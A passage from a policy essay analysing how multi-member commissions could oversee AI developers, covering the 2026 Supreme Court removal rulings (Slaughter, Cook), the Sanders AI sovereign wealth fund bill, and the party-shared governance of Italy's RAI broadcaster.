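Both sides raise valid concerns about hidden influence. A commissioner who fears dismissal may vote as the White House wishes without receiving an order, and the minutes will record only the vote. The justices of 1935 doubted that an official could stay independent of someone able to dismiss him at any moment. For-cause protection reduces the president's leverage but leaves members of Congress free to pressure commissioners, and it does not by itself put that pressure on record.

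### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Cook* (2026), which concerned Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause." In August 2025 Trump told Cook that he was removing her over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. A district court ordered that she stay in her post while she challenged her removal, and the administration asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order.

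The justices refused by five votes to four. Roberts wrote this opinion too, and only he and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority held that courts can review a president's claim to have cause, and can keep a governor in office during the lawsuit. The majority did not define "cause" exactly, but it set a substantial threshold that depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties.

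The decision rested on procedure. A governor must receive notice and a hearing before removal, though the hearing may be entirely in writing. Paul, Weiss, a law firm that summarised both rulings, lists the minimum as some explanation of the evidence, some way to respond and a deadline for responding. Cook had not been given a chance to respond. The lower courts must still decide whether Trump may eventually remove her.

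Roberts then explained why Congress may protect governors of the Federal Reserve but not members of the FTC. The First Congress set up the First Bank of the United States to maintain a sound currency. The federal government owned part of it, but its directors answered only to the private stockholders. The Second Bank had similar independence. Roberts took this as evidence that the founders wanted to keep monetary policy free from political interference, and he treated the Federal Reserve as the modern successor to the two banks.

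Kavanaugh stressed that the administration had never disputed the Federal Reserve's protection. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) quotes his view that any change "must occur through the legislative process." Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who also joined the majority, added that the administration had shown no real harm from leaving Cook in place.

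The dissenters in *Cook* objected on different grounds. Justice Clarence Thomas thought that almost any stated reason would count as cause and that the statute required no hearing. If the Court considered whether the protection was constitutional, he would have struck it down under *Slaughter*. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected to a long ruling on an undeveloped record. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the Federal Reserve's constitutional status was outside the scope of the case, and saw "serious tension" between the two decisions.

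Sotomayor agreed with the result in *Cook* but used her *Slaughter* dissent to question the line between the two agencies. She asked why, if the founders understood that some government work needs distance from politics, that should apply only to monetary policy. The Federal Reserve also does things the early banks did not, such as seeking civil penalties of up to $1 million a day. The majority's historical argument supports an exception for the Federal Reserve more convincingly than it rules out exceptions for other agencies.

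### What the rulings leave for a new commission

The effects reach well beyond the FTC. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Trump also fired Democratic members of the agencies responsible for workplace discrimination and unsafe products. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* reports that members of at least eight independent agencies challenged their removal in court. Each agency's position now depends on whether its work counts as executive, and more lawsuits are likely.

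Whether the president could dismiss members of a commission that held shares in AI developers, like the one in the Sanders bill, would probably depend on what else the commission did. If it also issued rules, investigated companies or sued them, its members would closely resemble FTC commissioners, and the president could probably dismiss them at will. If it only owned and voted shares, it would have a better, though untested, argument for protecting them from dismissal. The Supreme Court left room for organisations that Congress charters without giving them executive power, and mentioned Georgetown University and the Boy Scouts. The First Bank is a more useful precedent, because it was a company in which the government held shares without controlling the directors. But Roberts tied the bank's independence to monetary policy, and a court might not extend his reasoning to AI.

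Congress could also let someone other than the president appoint some of the members. Fourteen of the commissions in Bednar and Phillips's study have at least one such member. At the National Consumer Cooperative Bank, shareholders choose 12 of the 15 directors. Outside appointments make it harder for a president to leave every seat empty, but they may not protect members from dismissal, because under *Slaughter* that protection depends on the power an official exercises. Roberts allowed Congress to create independent bodies to help with its own work, which would suit an advisory panel better than one with the power to halt a training run.

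Gorsuch joined the *Slaughter* majority but saw a danger in it. For decades Congress had given independent agencies broad powers to make rules and judge disputes, and he asked whether it would have done so if it had known the president would come to control them. The same could happen with AI if a legislature grants a commission sweeping authority over developers because seven people would share it, and a court then strikes down the members' protection from removal but leaves the authority intact. The justices have usually removed only the invalid protection and kept the rest of the statute. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that *Slaughter* did not settle what should happen to the FTC's other powers. Congress could guard against this by specifying in the statute that the commission's most dangerous powers lapse if its members lose their protection.

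Bednar and Phillips argue for another limit, based on the president's constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. In their view, a president may not destroy a quorum if that would leave nobody able to execute the laws. They published this in June 2026, when *Humphrey's Executor* was still in force but looked likely to be overruled. The argument may still be available after *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's control over individual officials. But it would at most keep a commission working, and would not force a president to choose members of the other party.

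A fixed voting threshold above the party cap does not depend on for-cause protection. A president who fires every opposition member of a six-seat body still can't get four votes from the three who remain. To get the fourth, the president would have to appoint someone the cap allows, in most cases with the Senate's consent. Until then, the default outcome stands. The dismissals would therefore block any training run that needed the body's approval, but would remove the only check on runs that could proceed without it.

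## The Sanders bill and its seven-member commission for AI shares

On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which would let a seven-member commission cast half the votes in every large US AI company. Like the law governing the FTC, the bill limits how many commissioners can belong to one party and allows their removal only for cause, but it sets no quorum and no minimum number of votes for a decision.

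The bill has one sponsor, and its last recorded action was its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day it was introduced, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026). Mollenkamp, in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, thought it unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. Its commission is still worth examining closely because a later bill could easily copy it.

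### Half of every class of shares

The bill calls the transfer a tax, but companies would pay it in new shares. It applies to any company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centres, the chips and other hardware inside them, advanced robotics, or models that took at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train. Such a company would have to issue enough shares for the government to own half of the total. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100 and could not hand over 50 of the old ones instead. The existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would carry half its previous portion of the votes and profits. The company's charter could not prevent this, because the bill overrides any limit on the number of shares and any need for the owners' approval.

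The government gets half of each class of shares, which matters where founders hold shares with extra votes. Suppose a company has 100 ordinary shares with one vote each and ten founders' shares with ten votes each, so that the founders have half of the 200 votes. The tax doubles the total to 400 votes, giving the government half and reducing the founders' portion to a quarter. If the company could pay the tax in ordinary shares alone, 110 new ones would give the government only 35 percent of the votes.

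Whenever a company later issues shares, including to its staff, it must issue an equal number to the government. The government's stake could still rise above 50 percent, although American Action Forum describes it as permanently fixed at that level because of this rule. If a company with 200 shares buys back ten from private investors, the government's 100 shares become 52.6 percent of the remaining 190, and the bill does not require the government to return any. A company that underpays the tax faces a penalty based on a rate of 60 percent, which would also give the government a majority.

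### The mandate and the conflict rules

The shares go into a fund, and an Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, manages the fund and votes the shares. The commission must consult the Secretary of Labor and promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank these goals, so commissioners could defend almost any vote on a merger by citing a goal that supports it.

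The commission also picks people to represent the fund on each company's board, and must use its votes to elect as many of them as its shares allow. These directors must advance the same five goals, even at the expense of the company's finances or its other owners. The bill makes this a proper purpose under company law, regardless of state law or the company's charter. Nobody could sue these directors for pursuing the goals, or sue a board for going along with them.

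The rules on commissioners' conflicts of interest are fairly strict. Commissioners, their spouses and their dependents may not own any part of a covered AI company or sit on its board. Nobody who worked for one in the previous two years can become a commissioner, and former commissioners must wait five years before taking a job or a board seat at one. For what appears to be their first two years in office, commissioners must stay out of decisions that affect only their own or a close family member's former employer. Almost none of these rules apply to the directors the commission picks. The bill requires only that they be "qualified" and that they not also serve as directors of organisations outside AI.

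Every quarter the commission must publish how it voted its shares in each company, but not how each commissioner voted. A yearly report is supposed to cover what happens in the boardroom, but the bill seems to contain a drafting error. The report covers commissioners who sit on AI companies' boards, which the bill bars them from doing. Read literally, the report would be empty, and the people who do represent the fund would never have to account publicly for their actions. Neither the quarterly disclosure nor the yearly report would include phone calls to a chief executive from a commissioner or the White House.

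### Who would hold the keys

The president appoints all seven commissioners with the Senate's consent, but must choose them from lists that two congressional leaders submit. The Senate majority leader supplies the names for the chair and for the members who represent labour, AI expertise, and public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House supplies the names for the vice-chair and for the experts in fund management and privacy. The minority leaders submit no names. For the five specialist seats, the majority leader or Speaker must consult the senior minority member of a relevant committee, who has no power to object. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office nevertheless describes the names as bipartisan in its press release *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

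No more than four commissioners may belong to one party. When the same party holds the White House and both chambers, its leaders write every list. They can name four of their own members and three sympathetic independents, because the cap reserves no seats for the opposition. Feinstein and Hemel's finding that party caps now bring in real opponents offers little reassurance here, because it concerns appointees from the other party, which this bill does not require.

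If the opposition controls the House, the Speaker can list real opponents for three seats, but the Senate majority can refuse to confirm them. A Senate majority leader from the opposition has much more power, because the leader submits four lists and leads the majority that votes on all seven nominees. The president must nominate someone within 30 days of receiving a list, but the bill sets no minimum number of names. A leader could send one name and leave the president no choice, or send no list and keep the seat empty.

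The chair, who always comes from the Senate majority leader's list, can hire and dismiss staff outside the usual civil service rules. Only the appointment of the executive director needs the other commissioners' approval. All members serve five-year terms, which the bill does not stagger. If the first seven took office together, whoever controlled Washington when their terms ended could replace the entire commission.

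Because the bill sets no quorum, the common-law default would probably apply, so four of the seven members would have to attend and a majority of those present would decide. Three members could then decide how to cast half the votes in every large AI company, if a fourth attended. A party with four seats could meet without anyone else, and its four votes would still be a majority if all seven attended. This is the case in which a bloc of four made seven keyholders no safer than one. The four could also try to adopt a rule lowering the quorum, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did.

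A supermajority rule would help, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require one after *Slaughter*. Requiring five of the seven votes, one more than the party cap, would be enough to keep one party from acting alone, provided that the other three seats went to real opponents. The minority leaders would therefore need their own lists of candidates. Congress set a precedent in 2002 when it created the Election Assistance Commission, for which the leaders of both parties in both chambers recommend candidates.

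### What exactly half the votes can do

If the fund holds 100 of a company's 200 voting shares and all shares are voted, an ordinary resolution needs 101 votes to pass. The fund can therefore defeat any ordinary resolution, but it needs at least one vote from the private holders to pass one.

Some shareholders do not vote, so the result depends on which shares count. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI, Anthropic and many other large companies are incorporated, most resolutions need a majority of the shares present at the meeting, in person or by proxy. A company can choose instead to count only votes for and against. Mergers and most charter changes need a majority of all voting shares. The table shows what fraction of each count the fund's 100 shares make up when the fund votes yes and no private holder joins it.

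| What the company counts | All 100 private shares vote no | 90 vote no, 10 attend but abstain | 90 vote no, 10 stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for and against | 50%, fails | 52.6%, passes | 52.6%, passes |
| Shares present | 50%, fails | 50%, fails | 52.6%, passes |
| All voting shares | 50%, fails | 50%, fails | 50%, fails |

If even one private share is absent from a vote, the fund can pass ordinary resolutions alone. At a listed company with thousands of small investors, some shares will always be absent. To approve a merger, the fund would still need the vote of at least one private share.

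Electing directors is easier still, because under Delaware's default rule the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority. Each share carries one vote for every open seat, so if nine seats are open and the fund backs nine candidates, its 100 shares give each of them 100 votes. Private holders can tie only if all of them vote for the same nine rivals. If they split their votes, or if one of them does not vote, the fund fills the whole board. The bill requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow, so the commission might conclude that it must fill the whole board when it can.

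Other election rules give the fund less control. Under cumulative voting, where shareholders can put all their votes on a few candidates, a fund with half the shares could guarantee itself four of nine seats. Private holders who work together could also guarantee themselves four, leaving the ninth in doubt. Many large companies require an unopposed candidate to win more votes for than against. The fund could block every candidate under this rule, but sitting directors generally stay until someone replaces them, so a standoff would favour the existing board. The fund also could not dismiss a director between elections on its own, since that usually takes more than half of all voting shares.

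If too few commissioners were in office to form a quorum, nobody could cast the fund's 100 votes, and the private holders could not approve a merger without those votes. They might also be unable to hold a meeting, because Delaware's default rule requires a majority of the voting shares to be present, though a company's bylaws can lower that number. A court can order a meeting to elect directors and waive this requirement, in which case the private holders would choose the entire board. A president could therefore free a friendly company from public oversight by leaving the commission's seats empty.

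Managers decide on training runs and model releases under the board's supervision. Shareholders do not vote on these decisions, so the commission would have to influence them through its directors. If the fund's representatives hold exactly half the board's seats, a motion to stop a training run fails on a tie.

### Whether voting shares is an executive power

The bill limits the president's power to dismiss commissioners as the FTC's statute did. The court in *Slaughter* struck down the FTC's limits eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill. The commissioners' protection now depends on whether a court would consider voting as a shareholder to be an exercise of executive power.

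It can reasonably be argued that the commission would not exercise executive power, since it would do none of the regulatory work that decided the FTC's case. According to the Congressional Research Service, the *Slaughter* majority said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. A shareholder at a meeting, by contrast, uses rights that any other owner of the same shares would have. HR Dive adds that Roberts left open a possible exception for officials whose work traditionally falls outside the executive branch.

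An older case about almost exactly this kind of body supports the opposite conclusion. In the 1910s the legislature of the Philippines, then a US territory, set up a coal company and a bank in which the government held nearly all the shares. It gave the power to vote those shares to a committee of three: the Governor-General, the president of the Senate and the Speaker of the House. The two legislators elected directors while the Governor-General, who disputed the law, refused to take part. In *Springer v. Philippine Islands* (1928), a U.S. Supreme Court majority removed those directors. It held that legislators cannot choose managers for government property because doing so is an executive act, even when the government acts merely as an owner.

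The decision interpreted the territory's basic law, which expressly put all executive functions under the Governor-General, so it does not bind a court in a case about Congress. But the majority described the separation of powers as implicit in American constitutions generally. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, joined by Justice Louis Brandeis, dissented, arguing that these were private corporations that did not perform government functions, regardless of who owned their stock.

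Holmes's argument would be harder to make for Sanders's commission, which must use its votes for public safety and other public ends and can tell directors to put those ends before profit, a power no private shareholder has. The First Bank of the United States is also a weak precedent, because the fund's directors, unlike the bank's, would have to serve public goals. A court would probably treat the commission's work as executive and let the president dismiss its members at will.

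The bill has no provision for a court striking out the removal clause and leaving the rest. If that happened, the commission would keep half the votes in each company, but a president could dismiss the three members from outside the president's party. The remaining four would still make a quorum, and they would know that the president could dismiss them too. The president could then direct the state's votes in every leading US developer.

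Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, argues in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* that legal protection never made commissioners very independent, because they always had other reasons to please a president. Freedman would leave political decisions to elected officials and protect the facts by having accredited private testers measure how dangerous AI systems are. Public test results would help outsiders judge the commission's votes, but a majority of four commissioners could still ignore the results.

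### Whether Congress could hold a key itself

The Supreme Court has ruled out most ways of giving Congress its own veto, which would be an obvious safeguard if the president can dismiss the commissioners.

The 1974 law that created the FEC first let congressional leaders choose four of its six voting members and the president choose the other two. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone with significant authority to carry out federal law must be appointed as the Constitution prescribes, which for senior officials means nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. Congress rebuilt the FEC that year with six presidential appointees. The lists in Sanders's bill look like an attempt to get around *Buckley*. A president could object that a binding list, especially one with a single name, takes away a choice that belongs to the president. The outcome of such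 a dispute is hard to predict.

*INS v. Chadha* (1983) ended the legislative veto, which let part of Congress cancel decisions by the executive branch. Immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha to remain in the country after he overstayed a student visa, but the House of Representatives, acting alone, voted to reverse their decision. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights in this way only by passing a law, which requires the approval of both houses and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. The ruling also bars any law under which a president's instruction to a company lapses unless a congressional committee approves it.

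The closest case to a consent rule for a public enterprise involved Washington's National and Dulles airports. In 1986 Congress handed control of them to an authority that Virginia and the District of Columbia had set up. It also created a board of nine members of Congress who could veto the authority's budget, bond issues, master plan and choice of chief executive. Officially, they sat as individuals representing the airports' users. A group of residents opposed to aircraft noise sued, and in 1991 the Supreme Court struck the board down by six votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that if the veto was an executive power, agents of Congress could not use it, and if it was a legislative power, Congress had to exercise it by passing a law.

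Congress wrote the airports law so that if a court order stopped the veto board from working, the authority would also lose its power to make any of the decisions the board was supposed to review. Sanders's bill has no such provision.

Congress as a whole can still have the power to block some decisions. A law could, for instance, bar the commission from selling its shares or voting for a merger between two leading developers until both houses pass a resolution of approval and the president signs it. If Congress did nothing, the commission could not proceed. This would suit rare and serious decisions, but it is far too slow for a dangerous training run already under way. It would also work better against a president who wants to act than against one who refuses to, because overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house.

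Minority leaders can choose members directly when a body only gives advice. FedScoop describes a bill that would let them fill four of the ten seats on a commission on AI and the workforce. The U.S. Congress' *National AI Commission Act* would let each party appoint ten of 20 members. Such commissions can publish their findings but have no shares to vote.

### What critics and defenders say about the clauses

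Sanders defends the bill mainly on democratic grounds. He argues that AI companies built their models from the work of millions of people, so the public should own part of the result and be able to slow it down. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) make a broader case for public shareholding in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*. They criticise the Trump administration for buying into more than two dozen companies with little public debate, but they think the real issue is whether the public gets a say in how a few companies remake work and public life. This is a good reason to want public votes in AI companies, but it does not justify how the bill allocates them, since the party that loses an election might get no say.

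American Action Forum, a free-market policy institute, objects to the clause that puts public goals before a company's finances. It warns that directors who took orders from the government could serve political ends at the expense of customers and other shareholders, and that directors with no link to the government might go along for fear of retaliation. Defenders can answer that without the clause, a director who delayed a profitable but unsafe model might be sued. That is a fair point, but the clause protects directors more than it needs to. It would also protect a director who hurt the company as a favour to a politician and claimed to be protecting the public, and the other owners would lose their main chance to have a judge review the decision.

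The same institute doubts that the ban on coordination can work. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate the behavior of competing companies, yet its representatives would sit on all their boards with identical goals. The ban could also hinder safety. If the commission used its votes to have every developer pause large training runs at the same time, so that none fell behind by stopping, it would probably violate the ban.

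Under the Sanders bill, gross receipts only determine which companies owe the tax. Those companies pay it in shares, so they lose no cash. *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, from R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, wrongly describes the tax as a levy on gross receipts that would drain money from unprofitable laboratories. The tax would still be expensive for developers that depend on outside investors. A company that sells ten new shares to raise money must give the government another ten, so its existing owners lose twice as much of the company for each share sold.

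R Street also objects to section 4, which gives companies such as Nvidia and Tesla 90 days to separate their AI business from their other businesses. R Street argues that AI is now part of nearly all their services, and that the split would cut AI research off from the profits that pay for it. The bill leaves enforcement to the FTC, whose members the president can now dismiss, so a president could press the agency to be lenient with some companies and strict with others.

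The bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue a failing company. R Street argues that investors would expect a rescue anyway, as they did with the government-sponsored mortgage companies, even though those companies' debt carried a statement that the government did not guarantee it. The ban covers only the fund, so Congress could pay for a rescue with other money. Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses. The public would have paid nothing for its shares, but people who relied on the fund's payments would still be hurt by losing them.

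Those payments may be the bill's most awkward feature. The bill allows Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would start at $7 trillion, which would allow $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 per person. R Street expects presidents to push companies for quick profits before elections so that the payments arrive. The commission could raise the cash by getting companies to pay larger dividends, but they would then have less to spend on safety research and new models. It could also sell shares, but any sale to private investors would reduce the fund's stake to below half and end its veto.

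## RAI, the Italian broadcaster shared out among parties

Italy's Economy Ministry owns nearly all the shares of RAI, the public broadcaster. Since 1975 a parliamentary committee has also had some power over it, which gives parties outside the government a say. The parties used that influence to divide the channels and jobs among themselves, a practice called lottizzazione, after the division of land into building plots. A model that assumes keyholders act independently leaves out this kind of deal.

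### The 1975 reform

RAI began regular television broadcasts in 1954 with a legal monopoly. The government chose its managers, and in practice this gave the choice to the Christian Democrats, who led every Italian government from the end of 1945 to 1981. Ettore Bernabei, a party loyalist, ran the company from 1961 to 1974.

In July 1974 the Constitutional Court accepted the broadcasting monopoly in judgment 225, but attached conditions. The broadcaster's governing bodies could not represent the executive exclusively or predominantly, and Parliament had to have enough power to keep the news impartial. Parliament responded with Law 103 of April 1975. Under it, the speakers of the two houses appointed a committee of 40 members of Parliament, drawn from the parties according to their strength, to set guidelines for RAI and watch over its programmes. The committee elected ten of the company's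 16 directors by a three-fifths vote. The shareholders' meeting, which the state holding company IRI controlled, chose the other six.

Three fifths of 40 is 24 votes, and the Christian Democrats had only about two fifths of the seats in Parliament. So the reform stopped any single party from choosing most of the board, but several parties could still choose it together.

### How the parties counted posts

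The parties divided RAI's channels among themselves, though Law 103 did not assign channels to parties. They began with the board. Party leaders agreed how many seats each party would get, and each party chose the people for its own seats. Their members on the committee then voted for the whole agreed list, so it reached three fifths. The new directors divided the senior posts along similar lines, usually with a Socialist as president and a Christian Democrat as director-general, the company's chief manager. The heads of channels and newscasts then took on deputies, desk heads and correspondents proposed by the parties.

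From 1976, Christian Democrats ran Rai 1 and its newscast, TG1, while Socialists ran Rai 2 and TG2. The Communists won about a third of the national vote that year but got no channel. Rai 3 opened in 1979 with regional and cultural programmes, and in 1987 two directors whom the Communists favoured took over the channel and its newscast, TG3.

Italian parties used a points system to compare a large post with several small ones. People still call it the Cencelli manual, after Massimiliano Cencelli, a Christian Democrat official who devised one in the late 1960s to share government posts among his party's factions. Suppose three parties dividing up newsroom posts have agreed on shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent. If each of three news directorships counts for nine points and each of 11 deputy posts for three, the posts add up to 60 points.

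| Party | Points due | News directors | Deputies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 30 | 2 | 4 |
| Middle | 18 | 1 | 3 |
| Smallest | 12 | 0 | 4 |

The smallest party gets no newscast, but it gets as many deputy directors as the largest party, and all of its deputies work under a director from another party. They can object to a slanted story, or warn their party before it airs.

Judging by their behaviour, I doubt that the parties wanted an independent RAI and kept their posts only because none dared to give them up first.

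If the parties had all withdrawn from RAI together, each would have lost jobs for its supporters, guaranteed coverage and early warning of bad news, and the broadcaster would have been free to embarrass it. The arrangement hurt viewers and journalists without a patron. According to an old joke, RAI always hires four people at a time: a Christian Democrat, a Socialist, a Communist and someone who can do the job. In 1992 Bruno Vespa, then the director of TG1, openly called the Christian Democrats the newscast's "reference publisher".

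Corruption trials destroyed both the Christian Democrats and the Socialists soon afterwards. Law 206 of 1993 transferred the choice of directors from the committee to the speakers of the two houses, who were to pick a board of five. By custom the opposition held one of the two speakerships, which seemed to protect the board's independence. In 1994 the new majority broke with this custom and took both, and the board lost its independence.

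### What party control did to the news

In May 2001 Silvio Berlusconi, who owned Italy's largest private television group, led the centre-right to victory over the centre-left. Early the next year the speakers appointed a new board. TG1 and TG2 got new directors, while the left kept TG3.

In *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses* (2012), Ruben Durante and Brian Knight used the change of government as a natural experiment. They compared how much speaking time newscasts gave left and right politicians before and after the change, and used election surveys to see which newscasts people of different political views preferred. News on public television shifted to the right. Right-leaning viewers became more likely to choose it, while left-leaning viewers moved away from the main public channel, many to Rai 3. This switching tended to offset the shift in content, since some viewers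 who disliked the new TG1 stopped watching it.

Speaking time is an imperfect measure of bias, because ministers make news by governing and even a neutral broadcaster would have given the right more time after it won. But viewers also sorted themselves among RAI's channels by political opinion, which they would have had little reason to do if RAI had been neutral.

The study is also relevant to the main defence of lottizzazione, which the political communication scholar Paolo Mancini set out in *Elogio della lottizzazione* ("In Praise of Lottizzazione", 2009). Italian newspapers, unions and voters had long sided with particular parties, so few people would have believed a newscast that claimed to be neutral. On this view, several newscasts with known leanings gave the country a workable kind of pluralism.

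The defence of sharing is partly right. After 2001, left-leaning viewers still had a newscast to turn to, which they would not have had if the winners had taken all three channels. But it was the smallest of the three, and anyone who kept watching TG1 got different news because the government had changed. Sharing also protected only the parties that the others let in. For more than a decade, the Communists were the country's second-largest party but had no channel, and smaller parties never got one.

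Holding a share of the channels did not protect individual programmes either. In April 2002, at a press conference in Sofia, Berlusconi accused the journalists Enzo Biagi and Michele Santoro and the comedian Daniele Luttazzi of making "criminal use" of public television, and said that RAI's new managers had a duty to stop it. All three lost their programmes within months. Berlusconi had no formal power to cancel a programme and did not need any, since the managers could present each case as an editorial or contractual decision. This made his influence deniable even though he had made the request in public.

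The board gave little protection either. Three of its five members resigned in November 2002, and the remaining two, whom Italians called the Smart board after the two-seat car, ran the company into the following year.

### The two-thirds vote

Law 112 of 2004, known as the Gasparri law after the communications minister Maurizio Gasparri, in effect formalized the sharing of board seats among parties. The parliamentary committee elected seven of the nine directors, and each committee member could vote for only one name. With 40 members and seven seats, any six members who voted together could guarantee the election of one director.

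The Economy Ministry named the other two directors and proposed one of them as president. The president's appointment took effect only if two thirds of the committee (27 of 40 members) approved. Like the US Federal Election Commission's four-vote rule, this forced the majority to win some support from the other side.

The arrangement worked for a while. Berlusconi's governments accepted Claudio Petruccioli, a left-wing senator who had chaired the committee, as president in 2005, and Paolo Garimberti, a journalist acceptable to the centre-left, in 2009. The parties still controlled RAI, but the governing majority had to accept these presidents instead of naming one of its own.

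Law 220 of 2015, passed under the centre-left government of Matteo Renzi, kept the vote on the president but moved most of the power elsewhere. Blitz Quotidiano lists the law's main points as a strong chief executive, a smaller board that the committee no longer elects, and a president meant to guarantee fairness. The Senate gave final approval by a show of hands, so there is no record of how each senator voted.

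Under this law the two houses of Parliament elect four of the seven directors, the government names two and RAI's staff elect one. The board appoints the chief executive on a proposal from the shareholders' meeting, where the Economy Ministry has nearly all the votes. The chief executive then appoints the heads of channels and newscasts. The board can block the appointment of a news director only by a two-thirds vote, or five of the seven directors.

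The opposition can therefore block the choice of president, a post with little executive power. The government and its majority in Parliament can choose the chief executive without the opposition's consent, which gives them control over the decisions that matter most for the news.

A government can win the opposition votes it needs to confirm RAI's president by bargaining with the opposition party closest to it. In August 2018 the committee rejected Marcello Foa, the candidate of the League and Five Star Movement government. Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, was in opposition nationally but remained the League's ally in regional politics. In September, after talks between the leaders of the League and Forza Italia, Forza Italia voted for Foa, who was approved with the 27 votes he needed.

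### An acting president since 2024

In September 2024 Economy Minister Giancarlo Giorgetti proposed Simona Agnes as RAI's president. She was already on the board with Forza Italia's support, and her father, Biagio Agnes, had been RAI's Christian Democrat director-general in the 1980s. The opposition objected that the government had imposed a candidate instead of agreeing on one with the other parties, according to Il Post's *Si è dimessa tutta la Commissione vigilanza Rai* (2026).

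Of the committee's 42 members, 25 belonged to the governing coalition, 16 to opposition parties and one to a mixed group. The coalition was three votes short of the 28 needed for a two-thirds majority. From October, coalition members stopped attending. Il Post explains that this spared Agnes a formal rejection while the coalition sought the missing votes on the centre-left, which it never got.

The boycott over one appointment also stopped the committee's other work, which includes checking that RAI's news is impartial. The side that walked out benefited most from the weaker scrutiny. A commission that both confirmed an AI developer's managers and reviewed its safety record would have the same weakness, because a dispute over an appointment could stop the safety reviews too. Giving the two tasks to separate bodies would remove that weakness.

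On 2 July 2026, all 16 opposition members resigned, including the committee's chair, Barbara Floridia of the Five Star Movement, who accused the right of a systematic boycott. The coalition's members resigned later that day and accused the left of seizing the committee for its own purposes. The committee's rules cover the replacement of single members but not a mass resignation.

There was a precedent from 2008. By custom the opposition chooses the committee's chair, and the centre-left had proposed Leoluca Orlando. The centre-right instead elected Riccardo Villari, a member of the opposition Democratic Party. His party expelled him, but he refused to step down, and nearly the whole committee had to resign before the speakers dissolved it and formed a new one. The chair still came from the opposition, as the custom required, but the majority had picked him, much as a US president can satisfy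 a party cap by appointing a friendly member of the other party.

The coalition may have been discussing something similar in November 2026. *Vigilanza Rai centrodestra tratta con Calenda* (2026), from the news aggregator Zazoom, reports that it was considering a deal with Azione, a small centrist party, under which Azione's Matteo Richetti would chair the committee and Agnes's appointment could go ahead.

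By then the committee had been empty for more than four months. The speakers, Ignazio La Russa and Lorenzo Fontana, had asked the opposition parties for names by 16 November and received none. According to il Giornale's *Vigilanza Rai, è stallo per il muro della sinistra* (2026), the speakers were ready to appoint members themselves, starting with the parties' leaders in each house, but those appointees might resign at once or stay away. President Sergio Mattarella called it "unacceptable" that the committee could not do its job. On 20 November La Russa promised a new committee by the following Tuesday, according to Zazoom's *Vigilanza Rai La Russa promette la nomina della nuova commissione entro martedì* (2026).

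Both sides have a case. Stefania Craxi, who leads Forza Italia's senators, argued that oversight is above all a tool for the opposition, and that the opposition gives up this tool by refusing to take part. Her argument is weakened by her own coalition having stayed away from the committee for nearly two years. The opposition could have kept its seats and its chair, but a committee can do little when half its members boycott it.

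Meanwhile, Antonio Marano has been acting president for two years because he is the board's oldest member. He joined the board with the League's backing, so someone from the governing side has held the post by default. The two-thirds rule kept Agnes out but didn't give the opposition a president it had agreed to, and the coalition could wait without giving up the presidency. It couldn't have done so if the acting president had to come from outside the majority.

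### Article 5 and the reform bill

The European Media Freedom Act, a 2024 EU regulation, added outside pressure. Article 5 requires member states to ensure that public broadcasters are editorially and functionally independent and have adequate, predictable funding. The people who run them must be appointed through open and transparent procedures, using criteria set in advance, for terms long enough to protect their independence. They can be dismissed early only in exceptional cases and with justification.

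According to the journalists' union FNSI, the 8 August 2025 deadline exposed Italy to an infringement procedure and, together with discontent over political pressure, pushed the majority to speed up work on a reform. The majority hoped for Senate approval by the end of September, but a year later the bill was still in committee.

Under amendments to the RAI bill by two Forza Italia senators, Roberto Rosso and Claudio Fazzone, the board would choose both the president and the chief executive, and the government would name two directors, Radiocor's *Ddl Rai* reported in July 2026. The board's term would rise from three years to four. Gasparri, now a senator, said the bill strengthens Parliament and weakens the government, because the government would lose its power over who becomes chief executive, Radiocor reported in September.

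That change is real but smaller than it sounds. In a parliamentary system, the same coalition normally controls the government and both houses, so moving a choice from the government to Parliament does not necessarily give other parties a say. Whether it does depends on how Parliament elects its share of the board and whether the opposition can block a candidate.

The bill would weaken the opposition's influence over the choice of president. As Rosso described it in July, the committee would need a two-thirds majority to approve a president in the first two votes, but only an absolute majority from the third. In the committee that resigned, an absolute majority was 22 votes, and the coalition had 25. Under the bill's rules, it could have lost the first two votes on Agnes and confirmed her in the third. This would prevent deadlock by removing the opposition's power to block a nominee, but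 the coalition would then have little reason to bargain in the first two rounds.

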